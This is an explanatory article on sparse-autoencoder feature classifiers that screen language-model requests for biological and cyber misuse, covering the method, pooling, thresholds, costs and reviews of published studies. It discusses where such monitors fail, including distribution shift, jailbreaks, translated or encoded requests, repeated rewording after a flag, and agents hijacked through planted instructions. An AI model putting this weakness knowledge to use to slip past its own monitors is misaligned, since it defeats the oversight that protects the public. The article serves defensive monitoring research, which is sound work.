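# Sparse-autoencoder feature classifiers for detecting biological and cyber misuse requests

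## What is a feature classifier, and what is it meant to catch?

A feature classifier is a small statistical model that scores requests to a language model by how likely they are to seek help with something harmful, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), first converts the language model's internal activity into a long list of numbers called features, most of which are zero. The classifier then uses these features to score the request. The method's main attraction is that people can often tell what a feature stands for. A company can run such a classifier alongside its model and block, reroute or review requests that score too high.

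### Harmful requests that resemble legitimate ones

A company that serves a model to the public receives millions of requests, and very few come from people planning an attack. Far more come from biology students, clinicians reading lab results and security staff testing their own systems, whose requests can look much like an attacker's. Anthropic's post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Attackers can use this resemblance by presenting a weapons task as ordinary research.

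When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. The company expected many false alarms and accepted them so that it could release the model early. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on narrower rules, and in its own tests about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

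Security work raises the same problem in a sharper form, since companies pay penetration testers to do what intruders do. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw)
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
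- benign work, such as managing patches.

Within the high-risk group, a legitimate request differs from a harmful one in who is asking and under what authorization. A classifier is unlikely to be able to establish this from a conversation, because anyone can claim to be authorized. Developers therefore rely on rougher signs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model may search source code for vulnerabilities, but the safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, where the technique more often serves attackers. Any such rule will hinder some legitimate users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

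### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

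Single numbers in an activation rarely stand for anything a person could name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, build on two hypotheses about why. The first is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, so that the concept is spread over many numbers at once. The second, known as superposition, is that a network fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost, though not exactly, at right angles to one another. If both hold, a suitable method could recover the directions, and a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to do that. It consists of two equations:

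f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder, where a is the activation and f is the list of features. The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. Multiplying a row by the activation measures how far the activation points in that feature's direction, and the bias b_enc shifts the result up or down. The function σ then sets most entries to zero. Common choices are ReLU, which sets every negative entry to zero, and TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries. The second equation is the decoder, which computes â, an approximate reconstruction of the activation. It multiplies each active feature's column of W_dec by how active the feature is, then adds the results together with a bias.

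Training pulls in two directions. Templeton and colleagues minimised, on average over many activations, the quantity

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖W_dec,i‖

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a charge for every active feature, weighted by the length of its decoder column. Without that weighting, the autoencoder could dodge the charge by shrinking the features and enlarging the columns to match. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder should give up for a shorter list of active features.

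The full set of features is called a dictionary, and it has many more features than the activation has numbers. The Llama-3.1-8B dictionary in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, has 131,072 features, 32 for every number in the activation. The autoencoder trains on activations without concept labels, and people or other language models later work out what each feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it most.

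### Dangerous subjects in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary

Until 2024 it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large commercial model. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic then trained three on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

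One of the features responded to the development of biological weapons. Others responded to security vulnerabilities in code and to backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. Although the autoencoders were trained only on text, the vulnerability feature also responded to pictures of people getting past security measures, and the backdoor feature to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. This generality made it plausible that a monitor built on such features could detect a dangerous subject in new wording that a list of forbidden words would miss.

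Templeton and colleagues wrote that "the present work does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", and they warned against reading much into the existence of a feature, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. Similarly, a feature can activate on text about misuse when no misuse is intended. Several of the passages that most strongly activated the bioweapons feature read like general writing about the threat, of the kind that might appear in a public-health leaflet. A feature of this sort tracks the subject of a text, so it can activate on a request from a student of arms control as well as one from a terrorist.

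Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 examples for each of four features, and confirmed that when a feature fired strongly, the text nearly always matched its label. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, which left a gap in the evidence. That reliability matters at least as much for a monitor, because one that relies on a feature that fires on only half of weapons requests will miss the other half.

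### Three monitors, and how they differ from editing

A feature classifier usually draws on many features. In the simplest version, training gives each feature a weight, positive if the feature tends to accompany harmful requests and negative if it tends to accompany harmless ones, and the score is the weighted sum of the feature values. Each token in a request has its own feature values, so the classifier first has to combine them. Max-pooling does this by keeping each feature's highest value across all the tokens. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic built a similar monitor for bioweapons requests, described in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*.

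A natural alternative is the linear probe, which applies its weights directly to the activation, without an autoencoder. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares the two methods, whose formulas differ only in the input vector. Probes take little compute, and companies already use them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that score a model's reply while the model is writing it, averaging over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. A probe can also use the whole activation, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, but people cannot interpret its weights.

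The third type, a text classifier, is a model that reads the words of the request, the reply or both. One that reads replies is also called an output classifier. A text classifier is usually a language model itself, so it takes more compute to run than a weighted sum.

| Monitor | What goes in | How it produces a score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature classifier | SAE features of the request | Weighted sum, or another simple rule |
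| Linear probe | Raw activations | Weighted sum |
| Text classifier | Words of the request, the reply or both | A trained language model |

All three only detect. They leave the monitored model's computation unchanged, and the company decides how to respond to a flag. Researchers can also use features to change a model's behaviour, by setting a feature's value by hand. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the vulnerability feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote code with a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw. Other researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by suppressing features. Success at such editing is no evidence that the same features are good at detecting misuse.

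### Measuring a monitor

Every monitor gives each request a score and flags those above a threshold its operator chooses. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags at that threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. The best models on the same test refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. If a refusal counts as a flag, GPT-5.6 Sol had a recall of 66% and a false positive rate of about 1%. These figures describe a model with all its safeguards, not a single monitor.

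Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it can be badly misleading when used alone.

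One reason is that very different monitors can have the same AUROC. Suppose monitor A ranks 90% of harmful requests above every harmless one and the remaining 10% below every harmless one. Monitor B ranks every harmful request above 90% of the harmless ones and below the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. Monitor A can catch 90% of harmful requests with no false alarms, while monitor B catches none until it has flagged 10% of harmless requests.

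AUROC also takes no account of how rare harmful requests are. The operator wants to know what share of alarms are real, a quantity called precision. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

If 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of them. It also flags about 100,000 harmless requests, or some 1,100 for every harmful one it catches. To have only one false alarm per real one at the same recall, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about nine in a million. If half of all requests were harmful, nearly every alarm would be real, but the monitor's AUROC would be the same.

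In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the effect in a related field, the detection of AI agents that an attacker has taken over by planting instructions in the material the agents read. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. They also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, so these evaluations would hardly have shown the problem.

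The calculation for 10 million requests somewhat overstates the false alarms for a monitor that watches everything a model does. Most requests are about things like emails and recipes, and a bioweapons monitor should seldom misfire on those. Its false alarms will fall mostly on people who work in biology, for whom the rate may be well above the average. A detector's precision also depends a good deal on the mix of harmless cases. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, changing only the share of hard harmless cases moved precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

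Operators can also run monitors in sequence. In the safeguards Anthropic describes for Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic for cyber-related activity, and a language model then reviews only what the probe flags. If a second monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate checked the 100,000 alarms in the example, about 81 real alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain. This assumes the two monitors err independently, which is optimistic, since a question about vaccine production that wrongly triggers one may well trigger the other.

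Each of these figures holds only for the data used to produce it. A monitor that scores well can fail under distribution shift, when the requests it receives differ from those it was trained on. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, where none ranked attacks above normal sessions better than chance. One of these designs had reached an AUROC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second benchmark. Within a benchmark, fixed attack phrases and traces of the software that generated the examples were enough to tell attacks from normal sessions. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with harm, is called a spurious correlation.

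## How is a feature classifier built?

To build a feature classifier, a developer needs access to a language model's activations, a dictionary for one of the model's layers, and a set of requests labelled harmful or harmless. The labelled set can be fairly small. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used 2,610 passages that experts at OpenAI had labelled by hand for harassment, violence and other restricted content. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers for harmful intent on 4,046 requests, as reported in a 2025 Google DeepMind research update.

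### Choosing a layer

Building a feature classifier starts with choosing a layer, because each dictionary fits only one. Activations in the earliest layers mostly reflect individual words, and those in the last layers mostly reflect which token the model will produce next. Concepts like "making a pathogen airborne" tend to be clearest in between. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained classifiers on an early, a middle and a late layer of three of Google's Gemma 2 models, and the middle-layer classifiers usually performed slightly better. Smith and colleagues got their most reliable results at layer 20 of a 42-layer Gemma 2 model. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about three quarters of the way through a version of GPT-4o.

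No single depth suits every model, so developers usually try several layers and compare them on requests kept out of training. Each layer they try needs its own dictionary. Linear probes don't need a dictionary, and the default probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.

### Choosing or training a dictionary

The easiest option is to use a general dictionary that someone else has already trained, usually on web text similar to the language model's own training data. Gallifant and colleagues took all their dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for Gemma 2.

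Chat models go through further training on conversations, where special markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A general dictionary trained without conversations may work poorly on these models because it may lack features for what happens in them. Smith and colleagues tried training new dictionaries from scratch on chat data and training existing ones a little further on it. Both improved their classifiers by similar amounts, so they recommend further training, which takes less compute. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used this method for the newer Gemma 3 models. They took user prompts from two open collections, had the Gemma models write replies, and continued training the general dictionaries on the resulting conversations.

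Another option is to add text from the domain of interest to the dictionary's training data. Training minimises the average reconstruction error, so the dictionary's limited number of features mostly represent what appears often. A subject as rare as drying bacterial spores might get one vague feature or none. Bricken and colleagues therefore added extra biology text to their dictionaries' training data. They also advise including conversation markers in both the dictionary's and the classifier's training data if the language model's training data contained them, and omitting them from both otherwise. Smith and colleagues tried something similar, adding their classifier's training prompts to the dictionary's training data, and saw no significant difference.

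One person with a borrowed graphics card can train a small specialised dictionary, though it may not be very useful. DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, trained one with 6,144 features for a small Gemma 4 model in about 35 minutes. The training data were about 5,000 documents, mostly harmless biology, and 22 biology prompts from the project's own test set. DeLeeuw added a term to the training objective to separate hazardous from harmless text, but it stopped having any effect before training ended because there were too few hazardous examples. DeLeeuw has not validated the dictionary as a hazard detector. It reconstructs activations well, but low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a dictionary contains the features a monitor needs.

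Developers also choose how many features the dictionary has. A larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which could help separate vaccine production from weapons production. But it could also split one concept across many features, each too rare for a classifier to learn from a few thousand examples. The interpretability company Goodfire suspects this is a real drawback. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a personal-data detector for a Japanese technology company. The detector's dictionary has only eight features for every number in the activation.

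### Encoding each token

A running monitor uses only the encoder. The decoder matters only while the dictionary is training.

Many dictionaries are trained with TopK, which keeps the largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero, so whether it keeps a feature depends on the values of all the others. Suppose TopK keeps 64 entries per token, and the encoder gives a feature for aerosols the value 3.0 in two different requests. In a plainly worded request, 3.0 may be among the 64 largest values, so TopK keeps it. In a dense technical request, 64 other features may have larger values, so TopK sets it to zero. The monitor would then miss the concept in the kind of text where detecting it matters. TopK also wastes computation because the encoder has to compute every feature to find the largest, even if the classifier uses very few of them.

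Tillman and Mossing trained their dictionary with TopK and then replaced it with JumpReLU, which compares each entry z with a fixed threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold, each feature depends only on its own row of the encoder, so a monitor can compute the features it needs and skip the rest. Tillman and Mossing used one threshold for all features and set it to keep an average of 64 active per token, as before. McDougall and colleagues trained with JumpReLU from the start and let each feature learn its own threshold. Switching to a threshold seems to matter more for making features independent and reducing computation than for accuracy. Tillman and Mossing's classifiers did about as well when they left out the threshold and pooled the encoder's unfiltered output.

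### Pooling over tokens

Most classifiers need one list of feature values per request, not one per token. One approach is to use only the last token's values. This can work because a language model processes text from left to right, so later activations can carry information from all the earlier tokens. Smith and colleagues found that the marker at the end of the user's turn was nearly as informative for detecting harmful intent as the whole request, perhaps because the model combines information about the request there.

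Max-pooling takes each feature's highest value across the whole request, so a dangerous sentence in the middle still counts. It suits features better than raw activations. Each feature represents roughly one concept and is zero when that concept is absent, so the maximum shows how strongly the concept appeared. A single number in a raw activation mixes many concepts, so its maximum means little.

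A drawback of max-pooling is that it also picks up every misfire. If a feature fires by mistake on one token in 10,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1% in a request of 100 tokens and 63% in one of 10,000 tokens. Bricken and colleagues found that max-pooling gave their classifier about 100 times as many active features per request as using only the last token did, and they suspect this made the classifier easier to overfit.

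A classifier can also use the average or sum of each feature's values across tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) averages each feature over up to 64 tokens, which dampens stray activations but weakens the signal from a short harmful passage in a long text. Gallifant and colleagues sum each feature's values over all tokens and record only whether the total exceeds 1, which discards the feature's strength.

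### Selecting features

A dictionary may have more than a hundred thousand features, while the training set has only a few thousand labelled requests. With so many inputs, a classifier can fit the training set perfectly by relying on coincidences, so most developers use only some of the features.

The simplest way is to rank features by mean difference. For each feature i, the developer computes

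dᵢ = | average of i over harmful requests − average of i over harmless requests |

and keeps the features with the largest values. Tillman and Mossing pooled first, ranked by this measure, and kept 1,000 of more than half a million features. The exact number mattered little. For harassment, given all the training data, ten features were nearly as good. Mean difference considers features one at a time, so it may well select a dozen that all respond to the same thing.

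An L1 penalty selects features while the classifier trains. The classifier minimises its prediction error plus λ Σ|wᵢ|, where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and λ sets the size of the penalty. A feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. If one feature already captures a concept, a near-duplicate barely reduces the error, so its weight tends to fall to zero. Smith and colleagues selected features both ways, refitting the classifier without a penalty after the L1 selection, and got similar results.

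*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks features by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing whether a feature fired reduces uncertainty about the label. The developer should compute any ranking measure on the training requests alone. Otherwise, information about the test requests leaks into the classifier and makes its test score too high.

### Fitting the classifier

The usual choice is logistic regression, which adds a constant called the bias, b, to the weighted sum of the features and converts the total into a probability:

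s = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where xᵢ is the pooled value of feature i. A positive score gives a probability above one half. Training adjusts the weights and the bias until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

An invented example shows how much pooling affects the classifier's output. It has a three-token request and three features, for pathogens, airborne spread and school coursework.

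| | Pathogens | Airborne spread | Coursework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Highest value | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Weight | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

With a bias of −2.0, max-pooling gives

s = (1.2 × 2.0) + (1.6 × 1.5) − (0.8 × 3.0) − 2.0 = 0.4

and a probability of 0.60. The last token alone gives

s = −(0.8 × 3.0) − 2.0 = −4.4

and a probability of 0.012. Averaging over the three tokens falls in between, with a score of −1.0 and a probability of 0.27. The same weights and the same request thus produce an alarm, a near-certain pass or a probable pass. In practice, developers fit separate weights for each kind of pooling, which narrows the gap, but no weights can recover a concept that the pooling has thrown away. The coursework feature also has a large effect. Without the third token, the max-pooled score would be 2.8 and the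 probability 0.94.

A weighted sum lets one strong feature make up for the absence of another. A pathogen feature with a value of 3.0 would trigger this classifier by itself, though plenty of harmless requests mention pathogens. A decision tree can require a combination of features. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to feature values, and each result determines the next test. Bricken and colleagues drew a tree with two levels of tests on three features: one for contagious or dangerous pathogens, one for turning something into an aerosol, and one for keeping a pathogen viable. The thresholds were close to zero, so each test effectively checked whether the feature fired at all. A biologist could check such a tree quickly, but even the study's five-level trees were less accurate than logistic regression.

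Goodfire tested logistic regression against two methods that combine many decision trees, and chose a random forest, in which the trees vote. Its classifier labels every token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these, so it does not pool across tokens. A forest can capture combinations of features that a weighted sum misses, but its hundreds of trees make the classifier harder to read.

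### Rules without a trained classifier

The fitting step can be skipped. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the technical report from Alibaba's Qwen Team on a set of public dictionaries for its Qwen models, describes a detector that labels a text toxic if any feature on a short list fires on any token.

To make the list, the team took texts in 13 languages from a public collection, about 5,000 in each, half of them toxic. It set aside 1,000 per language for testing. On the rest, it computed for every feature f

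Δ_f = (share of toxic texts in which f fires) − (share of clean texts in which f fires)

and kept the one, two, five or ten features with the largest gap. There are no weights to learn. An operator can trace every alarm to a feature, a layer and a token.

The team tested the rule on two models, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. It measured performance by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). On English text, the best layer of each model, found in the middle-to-late part, scored above 0.90. Adding features beyond the first few helped little. Features chosen on English also worked fairly well on Russian and French, less well on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic.

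The report also suggests picking the layer whose best single feature has the largest gap Δ_f, which takes little compute. This layer was usually the best or close to it. When no layer had a strong feature, the team took the best feature from each of several layers and applied the same rule, which helped most in the harder languages. With a tenth of the feature-selection data, the detector kept about 99% of its average performance.

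The F1 of 0.90 comes from a test set in which half the texts were toxic. If precision and recall were both 0.90, the rule would flag one in ten clean texts, which is far too many for a monitor on a service where harmful requests are rare. The headline scores are also slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the test texts. The toxicity experiments include no linear probe for comparison.

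The rule may not carry over to biological or cyber misuse. Insults and slurs are often toxic wherever they occur, so one feature can be enough to detect them. But a request about weapons may be dangerous only because it combines subjects that are harmless separately, and an "any feature" rule cannot require several features to fire together. False alarms also accumulate as features are added. Ten features that each fire on 1% of harmless requests could together flag up to 10% of them.

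### Setting a threshold and acting on a flag

A classifier that produces a probability needs a cut-off, and 0.5 is rarely the right one. The 0.60 in the invented example corresponds to odds of about 1.5 to 1. If half the training set was harmful, those odds apply only if half of all incoming requests are harmful too. If the true share is one in 100,000, the same evidence gives odds of about 1.5 to 100,000.

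Developers set the threshold on separate validation data, often by fixing the number of false positives they will accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic searched for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within three limits. One limit was that the whole system could raise the false positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets a stricter standard, a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of false positives and misses, giving the most weight to false positives on requests unrelated to cybersecurity. They drew their validation and test requests from different sources to avoid tuning the threshold to the test data. These systems use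 probes and text classifiers, but the same procedures work for any monitor that produces a score.

A flag can trigger a second check instead of an immediate refusal. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Requests below the lower one pass, requests above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies those in between. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe's score determines which exchanges go to a small text classifier, and the final score averages the scores from both.

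According to Anthropic's help pages, a conversation with Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 automatically switches to a weaker model when a safeguard flags a message, but customers can turn this off. The conversation then pauses instead, and the user can edit the message and try again, or send it unchanged to a less capable model. This helps a scientist whose wording caused a false alarm, but it also lets an attacker try one wording after another. Anthropic charges for requests even when its biology classifier blocks them before any output, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

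### What a dictionary costs

Most of the compute goes into training the dictionary, and the classifier itself needs almost none. Tillman and Mossing trained their dictionary on activations from 136 billion tokens of general text and another 7.7 billion of conversation. For the original Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B took, and stored about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations. That produced hundreds of dictionaries, and a monitor may need only one. Even so, McDougall and colleagues describe full sets of dictionaries as resource-intensive compared with probing.

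A developer can spread the work of training a dictionary over many monitors, since the same dictionary can serve separate classifiers for biology, cyberattacks and personal data. The case for features is weaker for a company that wants only one monitor and has plenty of labelled examples.

The encoder adds computation for every token. For the 8-billion-parameter model in *Qwen-Scope*, an activation has 4,096 numbers and the dictionary has about 65,000 features, so encoding one token takes about 270 million multiplications. The model itself performs roughly 8 billion per token, so the encoder adds about 3%. If the classifier uses only 1,000 features, and JumpReLU allows each to be computed independently of the rest, the encoder needs only about 4 million multiplications, or 0.05%. A linear probe needs 4,096. All of these take far less computation than running a second language model as a judge.

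The developer may also have to repeat this work when the model changes. A dictionary describes the activations of one layer in one model, and a new model has different activations. The developer then has to train a new dictionary, work out what its features mean, select some, refit the classifier and reset the threshold. A linear probe also needs refitting, but that takes only labelled requests and their activations, and a text classifier that reads only words can stay as it is.

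Smaller changes to a model do less damage to its dictionary's performance. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries trained on the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as dictionaries trained on that version, except at the deepest layer. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) covers models made smaller by deleting weights. In a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the dictionary left 1.1% of the variance in the activations unexplained before pruning. This rose to 2.4% after a careful pruning method called Wanda removed half the weights. Simply deleting the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7% and reduced the average number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5.

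A fall of that size could badly weaken a monitor that relies on particular features firing. Even if average error rises only slightly, one rare feature, such as the one for aerosolised pathogens, might be lost. A developer who reuses a dictionary should therefore retest the classifier on labelled requests, even if reconstruction still looks good.

Goodfire's monitor takes its features from a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which reads each message alongside the model that answers the user. The company can therefore replace the main model without changing the monitor, but it has to run an extra 8-billion-parameter model on every message. By Goodfire's figures, this was still 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompting larger language models to do the job about as well. A probe on the small model's raw activations would save about as much and wouldn't need a sparse autoencoder.

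## How well do features detect biological misuse requests?

Most of the direct evidence comes from one experiment. In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful requests about bioweapons from harmless ones, and compared features with raw activations as inputs. They asked readers to treat the results like early findings shared at a lab meeting, and gave most scores only in charts. Later biological studies are smaller, or deal with proteins and DNA instead of requests.

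### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

Developers can also fine-tune a model to refuse requests about weapons, or use its system prompt to tell it to refuse them. Bricken and colleagues hoped that a classifier would fail on different requests than these methods do, so that using them together would catch more.

The experiments used two language models, a small research model with 18 layers and Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of 1 million features for Sonnet. The classifiers took their inputs from the middle layer of each model. They were trained on machine-generated requests and tested on several machine-generated sets and one set written by people.

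The feature classifiers used an L1 penalty, which leaves a short list of features. The linear probes used an L2 penalty, λ Σ wᵢ², which shrinks large weights but rarely makes any exactly zero. The team used held-out synthetic requests to choose the strength of both penalties.

### Machine-written and human-written requests

Features did well on the synthetic sets as long as the classifier used max-pooling. They matched or slightly outperformed the linear probe in the small model, and outperformed it in Sonnet.

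The results differed on the human-written set. In the small model, classifiers that used only the last token beat those that used max-pooling. In Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better than features.

The human-written set matters most to a company deciding what to deploy, because the company's users are people. Requests from one generator tend to share a tone, length and stock phrases, so a classifier can learn spurious correlations from them. A person may misspell the key word, leave out the context or mention the dangerous part in passing. The classifiers had not been trained on requests like these, so the human-written set also tested them under distribution shift.

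Tuning a monitor on synthetic data can be misleading. A developer with only the synthetic sets would have chosen max-pooling, which did worse on requests written by people. Bricken and colleagues suspected overfitting, and thought that spurious correlations in the synthetic data, such as one involving academic formatting, might also contribute.

These results don't establish that linear probes are better on human requests. The difference in Sonnet was slight, and the post does not state how many requests the human-written set contained. If it had about a hundred of each kind, a gap of one or two points of AUROC could easily be due to chance.

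### Translated and encoded requests

Features had their best result in a test of unfamiliar formats. The team converted one of the synthetic sets into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which writes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Features reached an AUROC of 0.96 on this set, against 0.90 for raw activations. This means the feature classifier ranked a harmless request above a harmful one in 4% of pairs, compared with 10% for the linear probe on raw activations. The gap was wider than on the original requests.

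A plausible explanation is that a feature for, say, dangerous pathogens responds to the concept in any language, so the classifier's weight on that feature stays useful after translation. In one example consistent with this, the team rewrote a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia in text-message shorthand. The linear probe's label changed, but the feature classifier still labelled the question harmless.

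The converted requests were still synthetic. Patterns such as requests for academic formatting can survive translation, and a classifier that relies on them will keep scoring well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested features on other subjects, under distribution shifts that included translation, and found that they often did worse than linear probes. Smith and colleagues found the same for harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The advantage on translated bioweapons requests may be real, but nobody seems to have reproduced it.

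### What changed the scores

Two of the team's choices about training data improved the feature classifier. One was adding conversation markers to the classifier's data to match the language model's own training. Consistent markers also helped the linear probe, so this benefit is not specific to features.

Adding biology text to the dictionary's training data raised the scores further on every set except the human-written one. The added text was synthetic, so the dictionary may have learned features better suited to machine-written biology. Bricken and colleagues did not test that explanation.

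They also tried to recover what the dictionary misses. The residual is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct:

r = a − â

The team trained a separate logistic regression on the residual and gave its predicted probability for each request to the feature classifier as an extra input. In a Sonnet run that used only the last token, features had done worse than raw activations, and the extra input closed the gap.

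More surprisingly, the residual alone did about as well as the features or the full activation. The team suggests this is due to shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty used in training pushes the autoencoder to represent every feature as slightly weaker than it is. Suppose a pathogen concept is present with strength 3.0 and the autoencoder encodes it as 2.7. The reconstruction then falls short by 0.3 in the concept's direction, and that 0.3 remains in the residual. A linear classifier can compensate for the weaker signal with a larger weight.

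If shrinkage explains the residual's success, the dictionary may still contain the relevant concepts. But a developer who adds the residual to improve accuracy loses some of the interpretability that features are meant to provide, because nobody can interpret the residual's part of each score.

The decision trees better show how useful single features are. They are less accurate than logistic regression, but trees trained on features outperform trees trained on raw activations. A tree tests one number at a time, and a single feature is more informative than a single raw activation. Logistic regression can combine thousands of raw activations, which largely removes this advantage.

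### Detecting biology or detecting danger

A bioweapons monitor has to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology, but it is easy to build a test that does not check this. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for suppressing dangerous knowledge. Its first step is a feature-based gate that decides whether a question touches on that knowledge. The gate used a general SAE dictionary for a small Gemma 2 model.

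To select features, they compared activity on biology papers related to bioweapons with activity on Wikipedia text, and kept features that were much more active on the papers. The gate then computes, for each question x,

ρ(x) = (tokens on which any selected feature fires) / (all tokens)

and flags the question if ρ(x) is above a threshold. Like averaging, this dampens stray misfires but can miss a short dangerous passage in a long request.

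The paper includes a proof that no other rule catches more hazardous texts at the same false positive rate, provided the odds that a text is hazardous depend only on ρ and never fall as ρ rises. This is a strong condition because it means nothing else about the text affects those odds, including which features fired and in what combination.

Muhamed and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of ρ on the Wikipedia text, so that about 5% of such text would trigger the gate. At that threshold, the gate separated most questions in WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, from general-knowledge questions. The harmless questions in the study's main biology tests came from history, computer science, geography and human ageing. A gate that fired on almost any technical biology could therefore do well on these tests and still be useless to a company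 whose customers include biologists. The 5% false positive rate is also far too high, since it would produce about 500,000 false alarms in the earlier example of 10 million requests.

DeLeeuw did include ordinary biology, in a study that audits refusals instead of classifying requests. The main set has 75 prompts: 23 harmless, 30 dual-use and 22 close to hazardous subjects. The aim was to check whether a model's internal activity agrees with its reply. The study groups selected features into five categories, including hazard-related vocabulary and refusal, averages them over the reply, and computes

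D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

where f holds the five category scores and s describes the reply as a refusal, an answer, a hedge and so on. The matrix T converts the description of the reply into the feature activity that should accompany it. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so D is low when features and reply agree.

On a small Gemma 4 model, D averaged 0.896 for the 59 prompts the model answered and 0.249 for the 16 it refused, a difference of 0.647. The D values of the two groups did not overlap.

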